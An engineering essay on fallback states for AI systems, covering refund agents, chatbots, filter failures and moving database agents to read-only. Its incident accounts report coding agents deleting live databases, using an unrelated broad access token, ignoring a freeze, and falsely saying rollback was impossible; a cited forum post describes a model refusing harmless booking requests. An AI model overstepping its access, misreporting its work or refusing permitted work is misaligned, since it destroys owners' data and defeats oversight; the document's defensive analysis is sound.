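The fallback also sets limits on normal operation. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated normal controller and a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747. Airlines had used those laws for more than 25 years when he wrote, and engineers understood them well. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the conditions that the secondary controller can handle. Similarly, if staff can reverse 100 payments a day, an agent shouldn't be able to make 1,000 before anyone reviews them.

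The guarantee doesn't carry over to AI agents. Engineers can prove where the cart's recovery region ends because they have equations for its motion, but no such equations exist for a refund agent. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) describes adapting such safety concepts to language models as an open question, because these models fail through deviations in probabilistic reasoning and by ignoring protocols.

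Agents' actions also tend to be discrete, as *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) observes about changes to cloud infrastructure. The cart approaches the wall gradually, so the decision module can track it, but an agent deletes a table in a single step. Without a hold or an approval before that step, the agent has no recovery region for that action. The time limit is easy to neglect even in control engineering. In *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems*, Adhikary and Dey (2026) criticize existing backup controller designs for setting no real-time deadline for correcting a dangerous course.

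### Independence and load

A reachable state is no use if the original fault disables it too. Sha requires that faults in the complex part cannot corrupt the simple part or the software that connects the two. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) shows that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller. It does not protect the system if an operating system crash also stops the safety controller or the decision module.

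AI workloads have many shared parts of this kind. The staff who take over may log in through the service that has failed, or the button that triggers the fallback may be inside the agent platform that has stopped responding. AWS's *Graceful degradation and configuration management* warns that when agents share a pool of resources, one busy background agent can slow down the ones that serve users. A substitute model that uses the same pool would slow down too. To check a candidate, the operator can list everything it needs, cross out the suspect component and whatever depends on it, and see whether the rest still functions.

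The agent's own judgement is also a suspect component. Ma and colleagues also varied what their agents learned about a broken protective step. Agents continued without the protection in 43 of 143 runs when they learned that the step had failed, in 44 of 143 when they learned that it was incomplete, and in 48 of 142 when its status was unknown. Because a clear report of failure made almost no difference, a design that relies on the agent to find its own safe alternative is a poor candidate.

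A business can also come to rely on an agent so heavily that nobody can turn it off. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) proposes a safety constraint that a deployment must never create technical or operational dependencies that prevent a rollback or an emergency shutdown. If such dependencies exist and losses follow, the operator should shut the system down another way, such as by revoking its credentials or isolating its network. A prudent operator would identify that second method while choosing the fallback state.

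Rolling an agent back to an earlier saved copy restores its memory but does not undo its actions in the outside world, so the agent may repeat a payment it has already made. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a remedy in which the system keeps a separate log of irreversible actions and checks it when restoring the agent.

The load check compares how fast work arrives with how fast the fallback can handle it. If 80 refund requests arrive each hour and staff can approve 60, the queue grows by 20 an hour and reaches 160 after an eight-hour day. The state may still be acceptable, but the operator has to count the delay for people in the queue as one of its drawbacks.

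### A refund agent in figures

The following example uses invented figures to compare the candidates for one refund agent. The agent receives 200 requests an hour, of which 80 ask for an $80 refund and 120 ask for information. Each unserved request costs the company $3 in follow-up calls and lost goodwill. Errors in the information cost a total of $12 an hour. Each wrong refund costs the company the full $80.

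The operator considers three target states. In a full stop the agent does nothing. In read-only mode it answers questions but pays no refunds. Under human approval, staff review 60 refunds an hour at a cost of $90 and catch 90% of the wrong ones, while the other 20 requests go unserved. With *e* as the share of refunds that are wrong, the cost per hour is:

| State | Calculation | *e* = 5% | *e* = 25% |
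|---|---|---|---|
| Continue as normal | $12 + 80 × *e* × $80 | $332 | $1,612 |
| Full stop | 200 × $3 | $600 | $600 |
| Read-only | $12 + 80 × $3 | $252 | $252 |
| Human approval | $12 + $90 + 20 × $3 + 60 × *e* × 10% × $80 | $186 | $282 |

Human approval is the cheapest state when *e* is 5%, and read-only mode is the cheapest when *e* is 25%. Approval costs $162 + $480 × *e* and read-only mode costs $252, so approval is the cheaper of the two until *e* reaches 18.75%. Below about 2.5%, doing nothing is cheapest. At 5%, a full stop costs nearly twice as much as doing nothing.

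An operator at the start of an incident rarely knows the error rate *e*. Suppose the team thinks there is an 80% chance of a mild fault with 5% of refunds wrong, and a 20% chance of a severe one with 90% wrong. The average is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 90% = 22%, so approval costs about $268 an hour on average. This is more than read-only mode costs, even though approval would be cheaper in the more likely case. An unknown error rate is therefore a reason to choose a state whose cost doesn't depend on it. Once staff have checked a sample of refunds and found that few are wrong, they can move from read-only mode to approval.

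The ranking also depends on how carefully staff review refunds. If tired staff catch only half of the wrong refunds, the last term in the approval formula grows to $2,400 × *e* and the break-even rate falls from 18.75% to 3.75%. Approval would then be worse than read-only mode even in the mild case.

The estimate of $12 an hour for read-only mode holds only if the fault is limited to refunds. If the agent is also giving customers wrong answers or one another's addresses, the estimate is too low. Read-only mode stays cheaper than a full stop until information errors cost $360 an hour, 30 times the normal figure, but a single serious leak could exceed that. A full stop is therefore worth keeping as an option for when the operator can't trust anything the agent says.

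### What published schemes offer

Published guidance on degraded modes focuses more on when to degrade than on which state to choose. AWS, for instance, describes five levels of maturity, from activating degradation by hand, if at all, to tuning automatic triggers based on observed results. An operator could reach the highest level even with a badly chosen fallback state.

CoSAI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) does give concrete measures. CoSAI is the Coalition for Secure AI, a project of the standards body OASIS Open, and it sorts short-term containment by how the system is built:

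| Architecture | Containment measures |
|---|---|
| Basic language model | Validate inputs, filter content, lower the temperature (a setting that controls how random the wording is) |
| Model with memory | Reset the memory, isolate sessions, purge the conversation history |
| Model that retrieves documents | Quarantine data sources, validate what the search returns |
| Agent | Disable tools, strengthen authorisation, check that it holds no more permissions than it needs |
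| Agent that retrieves documents | Combine the measures above, with a focus on the interfaces between components |

The list is a useful starting point for the fourth step because it names the parts that an operator can switch off. An operator can't choose a state from the list alone, since two systems with the same architecture can differ greatly in the harm they do. Most entries are also controls rather than states. "Quarantine data sources" doesn't specify what the chatbot should answer without its documents, and a lower temperature makes a model more consistent but not more accurate. CoSAI also advises staff to take forensic copies before they contain an incident, so if they plan to purge a model's memory, the estimate of switching time should include making those copies. The framework is guidance and reports no measurements of how well its recommendations work.

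AGENTSAFE comes closer to naming target states. When monitoring detects unsafe behaviour, the agent switches to a restricted mode, such as read-only or search-only, and the system quarantines the tool or data source involved. In its main example, a clinical agent tries to open records of patients who aren't assigned to the clinician using it. In the restricted mode, the agent can still summarise authorised charts and cite medical guidelines, but it can't run new queries or alter data.

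This restriction is rightly tighter than read-only mode, which would not have stopped the fault because the fault consisted of reading. The example shows why ranking capabilities has to come before choosing a state with a familiar name. As an example of what an operator might specify, Khan and colleagues also give a target of 200 milliseconds, with 99.9% reliability, for interrupting the agent. They have tested none of this, but their paper includes a plan to validate it with 50 to 100 test scenarios.

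A solar telescope at Ganyu in China provides some actual measurements. Tong, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *JW-ASTClaw*, describe a control system in which a language model decides what the telescope observes, with four levels for when the model is out of reach:

| Level | What makes the decisions | Reported response time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A remote language model, advised by agents that assess cloud, data quality and solar flares | Under 5 seconds from command to execution |
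| 1 | A language model on site, while the agents only summarise data | Under 0.1 seconds for the summaries, no benchmark for the local model |
| 2 | The older rule-based scheduler | Under 0.5 seconds |
| 3 | Human observers | None given |

A monitor moves the system to Level 1 after three failed calls in a row, and the switch takes less than 60 seconds. The switching time has been measured, but Level 1 is still partly a design. The station lacks the hardware to benchmark the local model, so nobody has shown that the model can handle the workload. Tong and colleagues tested the agents mainly on archived observations and don't compare the quality of the telescope's work at each level.

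They claim that the system can never become less capable than the automation it replaced. The claim is plausible for Level 2 because the rule-based scheduler had already run for two and a half years, much as the 747's control laws had a long record before the 777 used them. But the scheduler has no flare detection and distinguishes only clear skies from cloudy ones, so falling back to Level 2 reduces the scientific value of the observations.

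The four levels also cover only the case where the model is unavailable. The telescope relies on separate checks for plausible but wrong commands, and these reject any command that breaks a physical limit, such as the permitted exposure time. The checks protect the instrument, but they would presumably allow a command to observe the wrong object if it stayed within those limits. A refund agent has few comparable limits to check, apart from caps on amounts.

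### Target states for eight workloads

The entries below are starting points, and operators would have to repeat the comparison with their own figures. The entries for the clinical assistant, the telescope and the content generator follow the published designs described above. The others are illustrative judgements.

| Workload | Target state | What remains | What is lost | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
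| Support chatbot | Static FAQ with a route to staff | Common answers, contact details | Conversation, answers about a customer's own order | The FAQ is out of date, or staff can't handle the extra contacts |
| Refund agent, error rate unknown | Read-only, no payments | Information about orders | Refunds | The agent tells customers that it has paid them |
| Database agent | Read-only | Lookups | Corrections, unless staff type them in | The agent discloses records to the wrong person |
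| Coding agent | Proposes changes, can't merge or deploy them | Drafts and suggestions | Automatic releases | Hurried reviewers approve harmful code |
| Clinical records assistant | Summaries of authorised charts, no new queries | Summaries, medical guidelines | Searches, changes to records | A clinician relies on an incomplete picture |
| Automated vehicle | Minimal risk condition | A stationary vehicle with hazard lights on | The trip | The place where it stops is itself dangerous |
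| Solar telescope | Rule-based scheduling | Routine observations | Flare detection, graded response to cloud | The telescope misses a flare |
| Content generator for a game or website | Stored text, then templates | A working application | Fresh, tailored content | The stored text contains the same fault |

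## Chatbots and advice systems: static answers, human staff and substitute models

A company that switches off a support chatbot can replace it with fixed text, human staff or another model. The parcel company DPD relied on staff. In January 2024 a British customer asked its chatbot about a missing parcel, and the bot could not find it or put him through to a person. He then got the bot to swear and write a poem about how useless DPD was, and his screenshots spread on social media. DPD told the BBC that the error had followed a system update the day before, and that it had immediately disabled the AI part of the chat.

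DPD could disable the bot without closing its customer service because human operators already worked alongside it. The company's statement gave no figures for the extra contacts those operators received, so outsiders can't tell how well the fallback worked. Disabling the bot also didn't address the original complaint, because customers who couldn't get a phone number from it still had to find one elsewhere.

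### Static answers

A static FAQ suits questions that have the same answer for everybody, such as the deadline for returns. It is a poorer substitute for advice, because the answer depends on the person. A page can list the income limit for a benefit, but readers must work out for themselves whether their family qualifies, and they may get it wrong.

Staff can estimate what share of chats an FAQ could resolve by counting how many of 200 recent chats the draft page would have answered in full. If the count is 80, the operator should plan for the FAQ to resolve at most 40% of chats, because some people won't find the right entry.

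Each static answer needs a review date and an owner who hears about policy changes and is authorized to edit the text. Suppose a shop cuts its returns period from 60 days to 30 in March. Its chatbot uses the current policy, but the fallback FAQ, unused since January, still lists 60 days. Nobody notices until an incident, when the FAQ goes live and hundreds of people read it. An overdue review date would at least warn the duty manager to remove that entry before the FAQ goes live.

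An operator can be liable for a wrong answer from either a chatbot or a static page. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a man had asked the airline's chatbot about fares after his grandmother died. The chatbot told him he could travel first and claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. It also linked to a page with the correct rule, which did not allow claims after travel. Air Canada refused his claim and argued that it wasn't liable for the chatbot's answer. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia found negligent misrepresentation and ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. It held that a company is responsible for all the information on its website, including both static pages and chatbot answers.

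The decision is a useful guide for planning, although it doesn't bind other courts and it depended on the customer having reasonably relied on the answer. Replacing a chatbot with an FAQ makes invented answers less likely, but the company remains responsible for the text. Switching off the chatbot also doesn't withdraw promises in the answers it has already given. Staff need the chat logs to find the customers who received a wrong answer, and somebody has to decide whether the company will honour it.

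Visitors also need a notice that tells them what is off. Thoughtworks (2026), a consultancy, suggests gently telling users that "advanced insights are temporarily offline" when an AI search or summary fails. That may be enough for a search box, but it is too vague for customer support, where people need to know which task they can't complete and where else they can do it. A better notice might read: "Our chat assistant is off. We can't look up orders or start refunds on this page. If you asked the assistant for a refund today, please check your email for a confirmation before you rely on it."

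The notice should also give a direct route to a person for anyone in distress or with an urgent account problem, such as a stolen card. An operator can design a chatbot to answer a message about self-harm with a helpline number, but a static page can't respond to messages, so the number has to be at the top, where every visitor sees it. A phone line is unsuitable if its menu runs on the same language model as the chatbot.

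### Human staff

Staff can handle cases that fixed text can't, if there are enough staff. Suppose a company receives 600 chats an hour. Its bot resolves 70% of them and passes the other 180 to 22 staff, who can each handle ten an hour. Together they can take 220, which is 40 more than they receive.

| | Chats reaching staff per hour | Growth of the queue per hour | Waiting after three hours | Time to clear once the bot is back |
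|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bot working | 180 | None | 0 | – |
| Bot off, no FAQ | 600 | 380 | 1,140 | 28.5 hours |
| Bot off, FAQ resolves 40% | 360 | 140 | 420 | 10.5 hours |

The FAQ resolves well under half of the chats but cuts the growth of the queue by almost two thirds, because staff can already handle 220 chats an hour and every chat the FAQ resolves reduces the excess. The queue would stop growing if the FAQ resolved 63% of chats or the company had 36 staff.

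The recovery takes more than three times as long as the outage because staff have only 40 spare slots an hour to clear the backlog. New customers will keep finding a queue for 10.5 hours after the bot returns, and the operator should count that time as part of the incident. Individual customers wait less than that. If staff answer people in order, someone who joins behind 420 others waits 420 ÷ 220 = 1.9 hours.

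Callbacks let the company postpone some of the work, though the total stays the same. If half of the 420 callers accept a call that evening, the queue clears in 5.25 hours instead of 10.5, and six people can make the 210 callbacks in an extra 3.5 hours at the usual rate of ten an hour each. Callers who accept also stop waiting in the queue, so fewer people give up and try again by email and phone at the same time. The company has to allow time for second attempts because some people won't pick up.

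Triage means sorting people by urgency so that staff can answer the most urgent first. If a tenth of the 360 chats an hour are urgent, staff can answer those 36 within minutes, since they have capacity for 220. The queue still grows by 140 an hour, but the people in it can wait. Without triage, a customer who reports a stolen card when the queue has been growing for three hours waits 1.9 hours behind questions about delivery times. Customers will learn to call everything urgent if the form lets them, so it is safer to ask what has happened than how urgent it is.

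Staff may handle more or fewer than the assumed ten chats an hour each. They normally see only what the bot couldn't resolve, so with the bot off they also get easier questions and may speed up. But if they usually edit replies drafted by the same model, they lose that help and may slow down. At eight chats an hour each, they could handle only 176 an hour in total, and the queue would reach 552 after three hours even with the FAQ. A load drill would show the actual rate.

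Some conversations will be under way when the system switches to its fallback. The expected number is the arrival rate multiplied by the average length, so with 600 chats an hour averaging six minutes (a tenth of an hour), 60 are expected to be in progress. Each of those customers should see the notice, and staff should receive the transcript so that nobody has to start again. Before launch, the operator should also assign an owner for queries the automated channel leaves unresolved, an issue raised in an ITWeb (2026) article promoting a telecoms supplier.

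### Substitute models and the outages of 2026

A second model can handle the full volume of conversations, which makes it attractive when few staff are available. The operator first has to establish that it will be available when the first model is not, an assumption that two outages in 2026 tested.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began investigating errors at 06:04 UTC on 2 June 2026 and had identified the issue by 06:39. The errors affected its website, developer console, coding tool and API, through which other companies' software uses the models (*Elevated errors across multiple models*, 2026). Pingoru, a firm that tracks status pages, recorded the end of the incident at 11:49 (*Elevated errors on multiple models*, 2026), so customers waited five hours after the diagnosis. In the staffing example, an outage of that length would leave about 800 people in the queue even with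 the FAQ, and clearing it would take 20 hours.

A company that had moved its chatbot to OpenAI that morning would have avoided most of the Claude incident. But OpenAI had its own incident about 17 hours after Claude recovered (OpenAI, 2026). Some API requests took longer than normal to begin producing an answer, and its coding agent Codex wrongly rejected requests with a 429 response, the HTTP code for too many requests. A trigger that counts only failed requests would miss the slow ones, and software that responds to a 429 by waiting and retrying could keep waiting for the whole incident. The trigger should therefore include limits on response time and the number of retries.

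ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all went down on 3 September. Walker (2026) noted in *Widespread AI outage underway* that outages are common but that it was unusual for all three to fail at once. The times below are in Pacific Time.

| Service | Start | End | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | About 6:25 | 9:16 | An infrastructure issue |
| Grok | 6:30 | About 10:00 | An outage at a data centre in Memphis |
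| ChatGPT and Codex | 7:43 | Fix at 8:17, further errors until 9:55 | A routing error |

The explanations come from Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) and Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026). The reported times differ slightly. ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call* gives 9:15 as OpenAI's recovery time, but Engadget gives a later time, which matches the copy of OpenAI's status page in Pulsetic's *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026).

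Two of these rivals, Claude and Grok, may have relied on some of the same infrastructure. Anthropic had agreed to rent all the computing capacity of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre, and SpaceXAI, which runs Grok, apologised to unnamed "compute partners" for the Memphis outage. Neither company has confirmed that the Memphis outage took Claude down, and Xinhua found no public confirmation that the three outages had a common cause. An operator choosing a second provider can still ask where each provider runs its models, because different providers may use the same data centre.

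Using several providers doesn't guarantee continuity either. International Business Times' *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports* says that Cursor, a coding tool that relies on models from multiple providers, also had problems that day and attributed them to Grok and Claude. ITPro relays speculation that users of those two services moved to ChatGPT and overloaded it. OpenAI's account of a routing error doesn't support that, but any popular backup runs the risk of being overloaded this way. An operator should check that its usage limit with the second provider covers its full traffic, not just its test requests.

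On 3 September, a chatbot using an affected Anthropic model could perhaps have kept running without a new provider if it had a tested fallback to a Sonnet or Haiku model. Pulsetic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026) reproduces Anthropic's list of affected models, which includes versions of Mythos, Fable and Opus but no Sonnet or Haiku models. The accounts of OpenAI's incident mention ChatGPT and Codex, but not the API that another company's chatbot would use. An operator should therefore decide when to switch to a fallback by measuring its own requests, not by relying on news that "ChatGPT is down".

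Thoughtworks suggests using the same model from another host, which avoids most of the differences in behaviour between models. This helps when the first host's servers fail, but not when the model itself gives wrong answers.

### Why the substitute needs its own tests

A chatbot's behaviour depends on its system prompt, the standing instructions written by its operator. Teams adjust these instructions for months until the model follows them well. Researchers have tested giving one model's prompt to another model, and the results vary by task.

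The most encouraging evidence comes from chess. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) tuned prompts to help models solve chess puzzles, then applied the best prompt from each of seven models, unchanged, to the other models. Accuracy rose in 31 of the 49 pairings, fell in 16 and stayed the same in two. The prompt tuned for Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite produced the largest gain on its own model but lowered accuracy on five of the seven others.

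*Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) reports a less favourable result from a test of whether one statement follows from another. Across 11 models and 400 questions, a prompt tuned for a different model lowered accuracy by only 1.4% on average, but the models gave the same answer as under their original prompt in only 90.4% of cases. The second figure matters more to a support team. If the answer about cancelling within 14 days is among those that change, customers will get different advice after the switch, and the overall score won't reveal it. Testers should therefore compare the two models answer by answer.

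A prompt shortened for one model can also fail completely on another. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) describes an experiment that shortened prompts containing worked examples as far as possible for one model and then ran them on five others. The prompt shortened for Gemma 2 9B worked on all five, with an average score of 96.7% for keeping to the required constraints. The one shortened for Qwen 2.5 32B failed on every other model. An operator who has trimmed a prompt to save money may have removed parts that another model needs.

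These experiments are good evidence that a prompt's effect can change from model to model, but an operator can't use them to predict how large the change will be for its own chatbot. None of them involved customer service, and none measured whether a model followed a refund policy or protected personal data.

Refusals need separate tests because either a content filter or the model itself may cause them. In *Azure OpenAI returns "I cannot assist" despite content filters*, Mujtaba (2026) complained on a Microsoft support forum that a service was refusing harmless requests to book medical appointments, although he had set two of its filters to block as little as possible. The wording suggests that the model was refusing, and changing the filter settings wouldn't prevent that. One forum post can't show how common the problem is, but operators should test ordinary requests as well as dangerous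 ones, because a substitute that refuses to book appointments is safe but useless to a clinic.

A company that switches its chatbot to another model or region may lose some of the filters around it. Microsoft's cloud service Azure applies its content filters to the models it sells directly, so a company that switches to another vendor has to set up equivalents. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* lists only four regions (Central US, East US, France Central and Canada East) that support groundedness detection, which flags answers that the source documents don't back up. If a company moves its chatbot from France Central to a region outside that list, the same model will still answer, but without this check.

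This testing has to continue as long as the substitute is in the plan, because vendors update their models and the operator changes its own prompts. Some developers also reroute requests between their own models, which the operator may not control. Thoughtworks, which sells engineering services, concedes that keeping several models tested adds complexity. The operator can reduce the testing by giving the substitute a narrower job. A backup that answers general questions and has no access to customer accounts needs fewer tests than a full replacement, and staff can handle the other requests.

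### When the content filter itself fails

A chatbot can lose its filter while the model keeps working. In that case Azure's filter, unlike cdot65's plugin, fails open by default. If it is down or can't finish in time, the request still completes, and the user can receive an answer that no filter has checked. Microsoft leaves it to the operator to notice, and the response code doesn't help much:

| What happened | Code | How the software can tell |
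|---|---|---|
| The answer passed the filter | 200 (success) | The finish reason is "stop" or "length" |
| The filter blocked all or part of the answer | 200 (success) | The finish reason is "content_filter" |
| The filter didn't run | 200 (success) | The filter results contain an error object, with the code "content_filter_error" |
| The filter blocked the user's message | 400 (error) | The error code is "content_filter" |

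The finish reason doesn't show that an answer is unfiltered either. In Microsoft's example of an unfiltered answer, the finish reason is "length", which an approved answer can also have. Software that checks only the response code and the finish reason will therefore pass the text on. Microsoft advises developers to check that the filter results contain no error object, and an operator can verify in a few minutes whether its own code does this.

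The operator also has to decide what the customer sees when the software finds an error object. Suppose the bot sends 3,000 replies an hour and the filter fails to run on 2% of them, or 60 replies (again, invented figures). The software can hold those 60 and request each answer again. If the failures are independent, the filter also fails on 2% of the retries, which leaves about one reply an hour, and that customer gets fixed text with a link to staff. If the filter is down completely, all the retries fail too and only add load, so the whole chatbot should switch to its FAQ after a set number of consecutive failures.

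Many chatbots stream their answers, displaying each segment as soon as it is ready, so a filter's warning can arrive too late, after the text is on the screen. To prevent this, the software would have to hold each segment until it has checked the filter results, which would make every reply slightly slower. An operator may reasonably prefer speed for a bot that recommends films, but a health service has much more to lose from a single unfiltered answer.

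The case in the bottom row of the table poses a different risk. Software with automatic failover may treat a 400 response as a technical error and send the same message to the substitute model. If the substitute's filter is weaker or missing, the blocked message bypasses the original filter. Failover rules should therefore exclude requests that a filter has refused.

A customer whose message is blocked may also need help. Azure's filter covers self-harm, so someone who writes about wanting to hurt themselves could trigger it, and a chatbot that replies "Something went wrong, please try again" offers that person no help. The fixed text for blocked messages should give a crisis line and the same direct route to human staff that the static FAQ gives.

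## Agents that change data, code or money: withdrawing write access

Turning off a faulty chatbot stops its wrong answers, but turning off an agent that edits records, deploys code or pays out money doesn't undo the changes it has already made, and may interrupt another one halfway through. The operator therefore has to withdraw the agent's write access and then deal with the work it left unfinished.

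The database, cloud account or payment service that carries out an agent's changes has to enforce any degraded mode that blocks them. Telling the agent to stop is not enough, because the model may not follow the instruction. Once a database has revoked an account's write access, it rejects any change the agent attempts through that account.

### The Replit deletion, July 2025

Replit lets people build software by describing it to an AI agent. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin was using it to build an app when the agent deleted the app's live database. Fortune (2025) reported that this wiped out data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The deletion happened during a "code and action freeze", which was supposed to prevent any change to the live system.

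The freeze existed only as instructions to the agent. Lemkin's company, SaaStr, says the instructions included eleven warnings in capital letters and that Replit offered no way to enforce a freeze. The agent could write to the live database throughout the freeze because Replit apps then used one database for both testing and live customer data.

The agent also reported that Replit's rollback function couldn't restore the data. This was false, and Lemkin recovered the data himself. Staff therefore need recovery instructions they can read without asking the agent.

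Within days, Replit's chief executive announced changes including separate databases for development and live use, better rollback, and a planning mode in which users can discuss ideas with the agent without risking their code. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* reported that the separate databases launched in beta. The agent can now edit the development database but only read the live one, according to Replit's *Development and production databases*. It reads the live data through a replica, a copy that the platform keeps up to date and that the agent cannot change.

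The separation would have blocked the July deletion at the resource. The planning mode is a weaker protection, and SaaStr doubted that it would truly enforce a freeze. Some gaps also remain in the separation:

- When a user publishes an app, Replit applies the agent's changes to the structure of the development database to the live one too, and these can include deleted columns. Replit flags changes that could remove data and waits for the user's approval.
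- The restriction applies to the live database that Replit manages. A user who has connected the app to an outside database must set the limits there.
- Some older apps may still use one database for both purposes. Replit explains how to check for this by comparing the two connection addresses.

### The PocketOS deletion, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings and payments. Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database on 24 April 2026, the date given in the AI Incident Database's *Railway API*.

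PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published his account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was working in staging, a test version of the system, when it ran into a credential problem. It responded by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. The deletion took nine seconds and used an access token that Crane had created for managing web domains, which the agent took from a file unrelated to its task.

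The backups on the volume disappeared as well, and the newest backup Crane could restore was three months old. The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

Crane says that Cursor's standing instructions and his own project rules both prohibited destructive actions unless the user asked for them. When he asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote a message saying that it had broken the rules. A model writes such a message after the event, so it is weak evidence of what caused the deletion. The deletion itself is much better evidence that written rules can fail.

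Mahmoud Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, gives Railway's side. The token had access to everything in the account. Crane complained that Railway offered no narrower tokens. Abdelwahab says it did, but that the process of creating a token didn't make the right choice obvious. Railway's dashboard already delayed deletions by 48 hours, but the API, which the agent used, carried them out immediately. Railway has since added the same delay to the API.

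Railway also kept separate disaster backups off-site, and the deletion had only made the customer's own backups look unavailable. Tom's Hardware (2026) reports that Railway had restored the data, apparently in full, by 27 April.

| | Replit | PocketOS |
|---|---|---|
| The limit in words | A code freeze | Rules against destructive actions |
| Access that remained | Direct write access to the live database | A token for the whole hosting account |
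| How the data came back | Rollback, which the agent had said was impossible | The hosting company restored it about three days later |
| Later change at the resource | The agent can only read the live database | Deletions take effect after 48 hours |

Withdrawing the agent's write access inside the database would not have protected PocketOS, because the agent deleted the storage that held the database. Blocked agents have sometimes looked for another way to reach the same goal. An operator therefore has to check every credential the agent can reach, including ones staff created for other purposes. Khan and colleagues recommend access keys that work only for the data and tools an agent needs.

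Nine seconds is also too short for an alarm to go off and a person to decide what to do, so the limit has to be in force during normal operation. Railway's 48-hour delay is, much like the held refunds described earlier. But it covers deleting a whole volume, and presumably wouldn't help if an agent overwrote thousands of individual records with wrong values.

### Moving a database agent to read-only

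Suppose a database agent has started making wrong corrections, and the operator wants it to keep answering questions. The move to read-only has five steps:

1. Stop new tasks. Staff close the form or queue that feeds the agent, so that no new request starts and then fails halfway.
2. Revoke write rights. This includes the agent's rights in the database and any other credential that would let it change or delete the data.
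3. Deal with open sessions, the connections that the agent already has to the database. Staff record what each one was doing and then end it.
4. Pause queues and scheduled jobs that carry out the agent's earlier requests.
5. Verify the result with a test write that must fail.

If the agent is doing serious harm, the second step should come first, even though more tasks will then break off in the middle.

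Open sessions need attention because a revocation may not reach work that has already begun. PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database, checks an account's rights when a command starts. After a revocation it refuses the session's next change, but a long update that is already running carries on. If staff end the session, the database undoes any transaction that the session hadn't completed. (A transaction is a group of changes that take effect together or not at all.)

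A request to disconnect is not enough to withdraw an agent's write access. One PostgreSQL proposal would let the server send connected software a request to disconnect when convenient, but the connection would remain fully usable until then.

The fourth step is easy to overlook. Suppose the agent writes price corrections to a file, and a scheduled job copies them into the database at 02:00 every night using the job's own account. If staff revoke the agent's rights at 16:00, the job will still apply the agent's wrong prices ten hours later. Staff should pause such a job and keep the file so they can work out which corrections were sound.

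Staff have to run the test write from the agent's own account and over its usual connection, since a test from an administrator's account doesn't show whether the agent can still write. An update that matches no rows is a safe test. PostgreSQL still requires permission to update the table, so the command should fail, and if it succeeds, it changes nothing. Staff can repeat the test for insertions and deletions on each important table. They should also check that an ordinary lookup still works, because if it fails, they have mistakenly stopped the agent completely.

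The wording of the error also matters, because "Permission denied" means the account lacks the right to write, while "Cannot execute INSERT in a read-only transaction" may come from a much weaker protection.

### Gaps in a read-only database

PostgreSQL has a setting that makes every new transaction read-only by default. Postgres Weekly's *"Read-Only" Mode for PostgreSQL* switches it on for a whole database server, and an attempt to insert a row then fails. The same session then turns the setting off for itself with one command and successfully inserts a row. postgresqlco.nf's *default_transaction_read_only* describes the setting as useful against accidental changes but not really a security setting.

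A read-only transaction also doesn't block every write. According to PostgreSQL's *SET TRANSACTION*, it rules out the ordinary commands for changing permanent tables but doesn't prevent all writes to disk. The restriction may not extend to other databases either. In *Options to control remote transactions’ access/deferrable modes in postgres_fdw*, Fujita shows a read-only transaction inserting a row on a linked server. PostgreSQL's developers have been adding protection against this for version 19, but Fujii (2026) reported in *postgres_fdw* that September that it doesn't take effect for a query result that is already open. An operator whose database has such links should also revoke the agent's rights on the linked servers.

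A firmer approach is to revoke the account's write privileges, which the agent can't restore by changing a setting. This fails, however, if the account owns the tables. Crunchy Data's *Privileges*, a copy of the PostgreSQL manual, explains that the right to modify or destroy a table comes with ownership and can't be revoked separately. Members of the owning role (PostgreSQL's term for an account or group) can inherit that right. Owners can revoke their own ordinary write privileges, according to an older edition of the PostgreSQL manual. But PostgreSQL's *REVOKE* explains that they always keep the power to grant privileges, so they can restore their own write access.

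This problem is especially likely with coding agents, because the account that creates a table normally becomes its owner. If an agent built the database through its own account, the operator has to transfer ownership of the tables to another account before launch. Otherwise the agent can still delete them in what staff believe is read-only mode.

An agent without any write privileges can sometimes still change data by calling functions stored in the database. A function normally runs with the privileges of whoever calls it, but its author can make it run with its owner's privileges. If an administrator wrote such a function to correct addresses, an agent whose account may execute it can still change addresses. PostgreSQL allows every account to execute new functions by default, so staff need to review these functions and revoke that right where necessary. The zero-row test doesn't detect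 this gap because it checks tables, not functions.

The simplest solution is a separate read-only account, prepared and tested before launch. Fennema-Nio (2026), in the discussion *Read-only connection mode for AI workflows*, describes two obstacles. PostgreSQL has no simple way to copy only the read permissions of an existing account and keep the copy up to date, and the people who want such an account often lack permission to create one. He would prefer a setting that users could lock, while another developer in the discussion argues that a dedicated account is the right tool.

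A read replica avoids most of these problems because it doesn't accept changes, even from a table's owner. Its data can be slightly out of date, however, so an agent may tell a customer that an order placed a few seconds earlier doesn't exist. The operator still has to remove the agent's credentials for the main database.

### Credentials that outlive their revocation

Cloud services often give software temporary credentials that expire after a fixed time. The service that receives one may check only its signature and expiry time, not whether anyone has withdrawn it. In that case, if staff block the agent from obtaining new credentials, the one it already holds keeps working until it expires.

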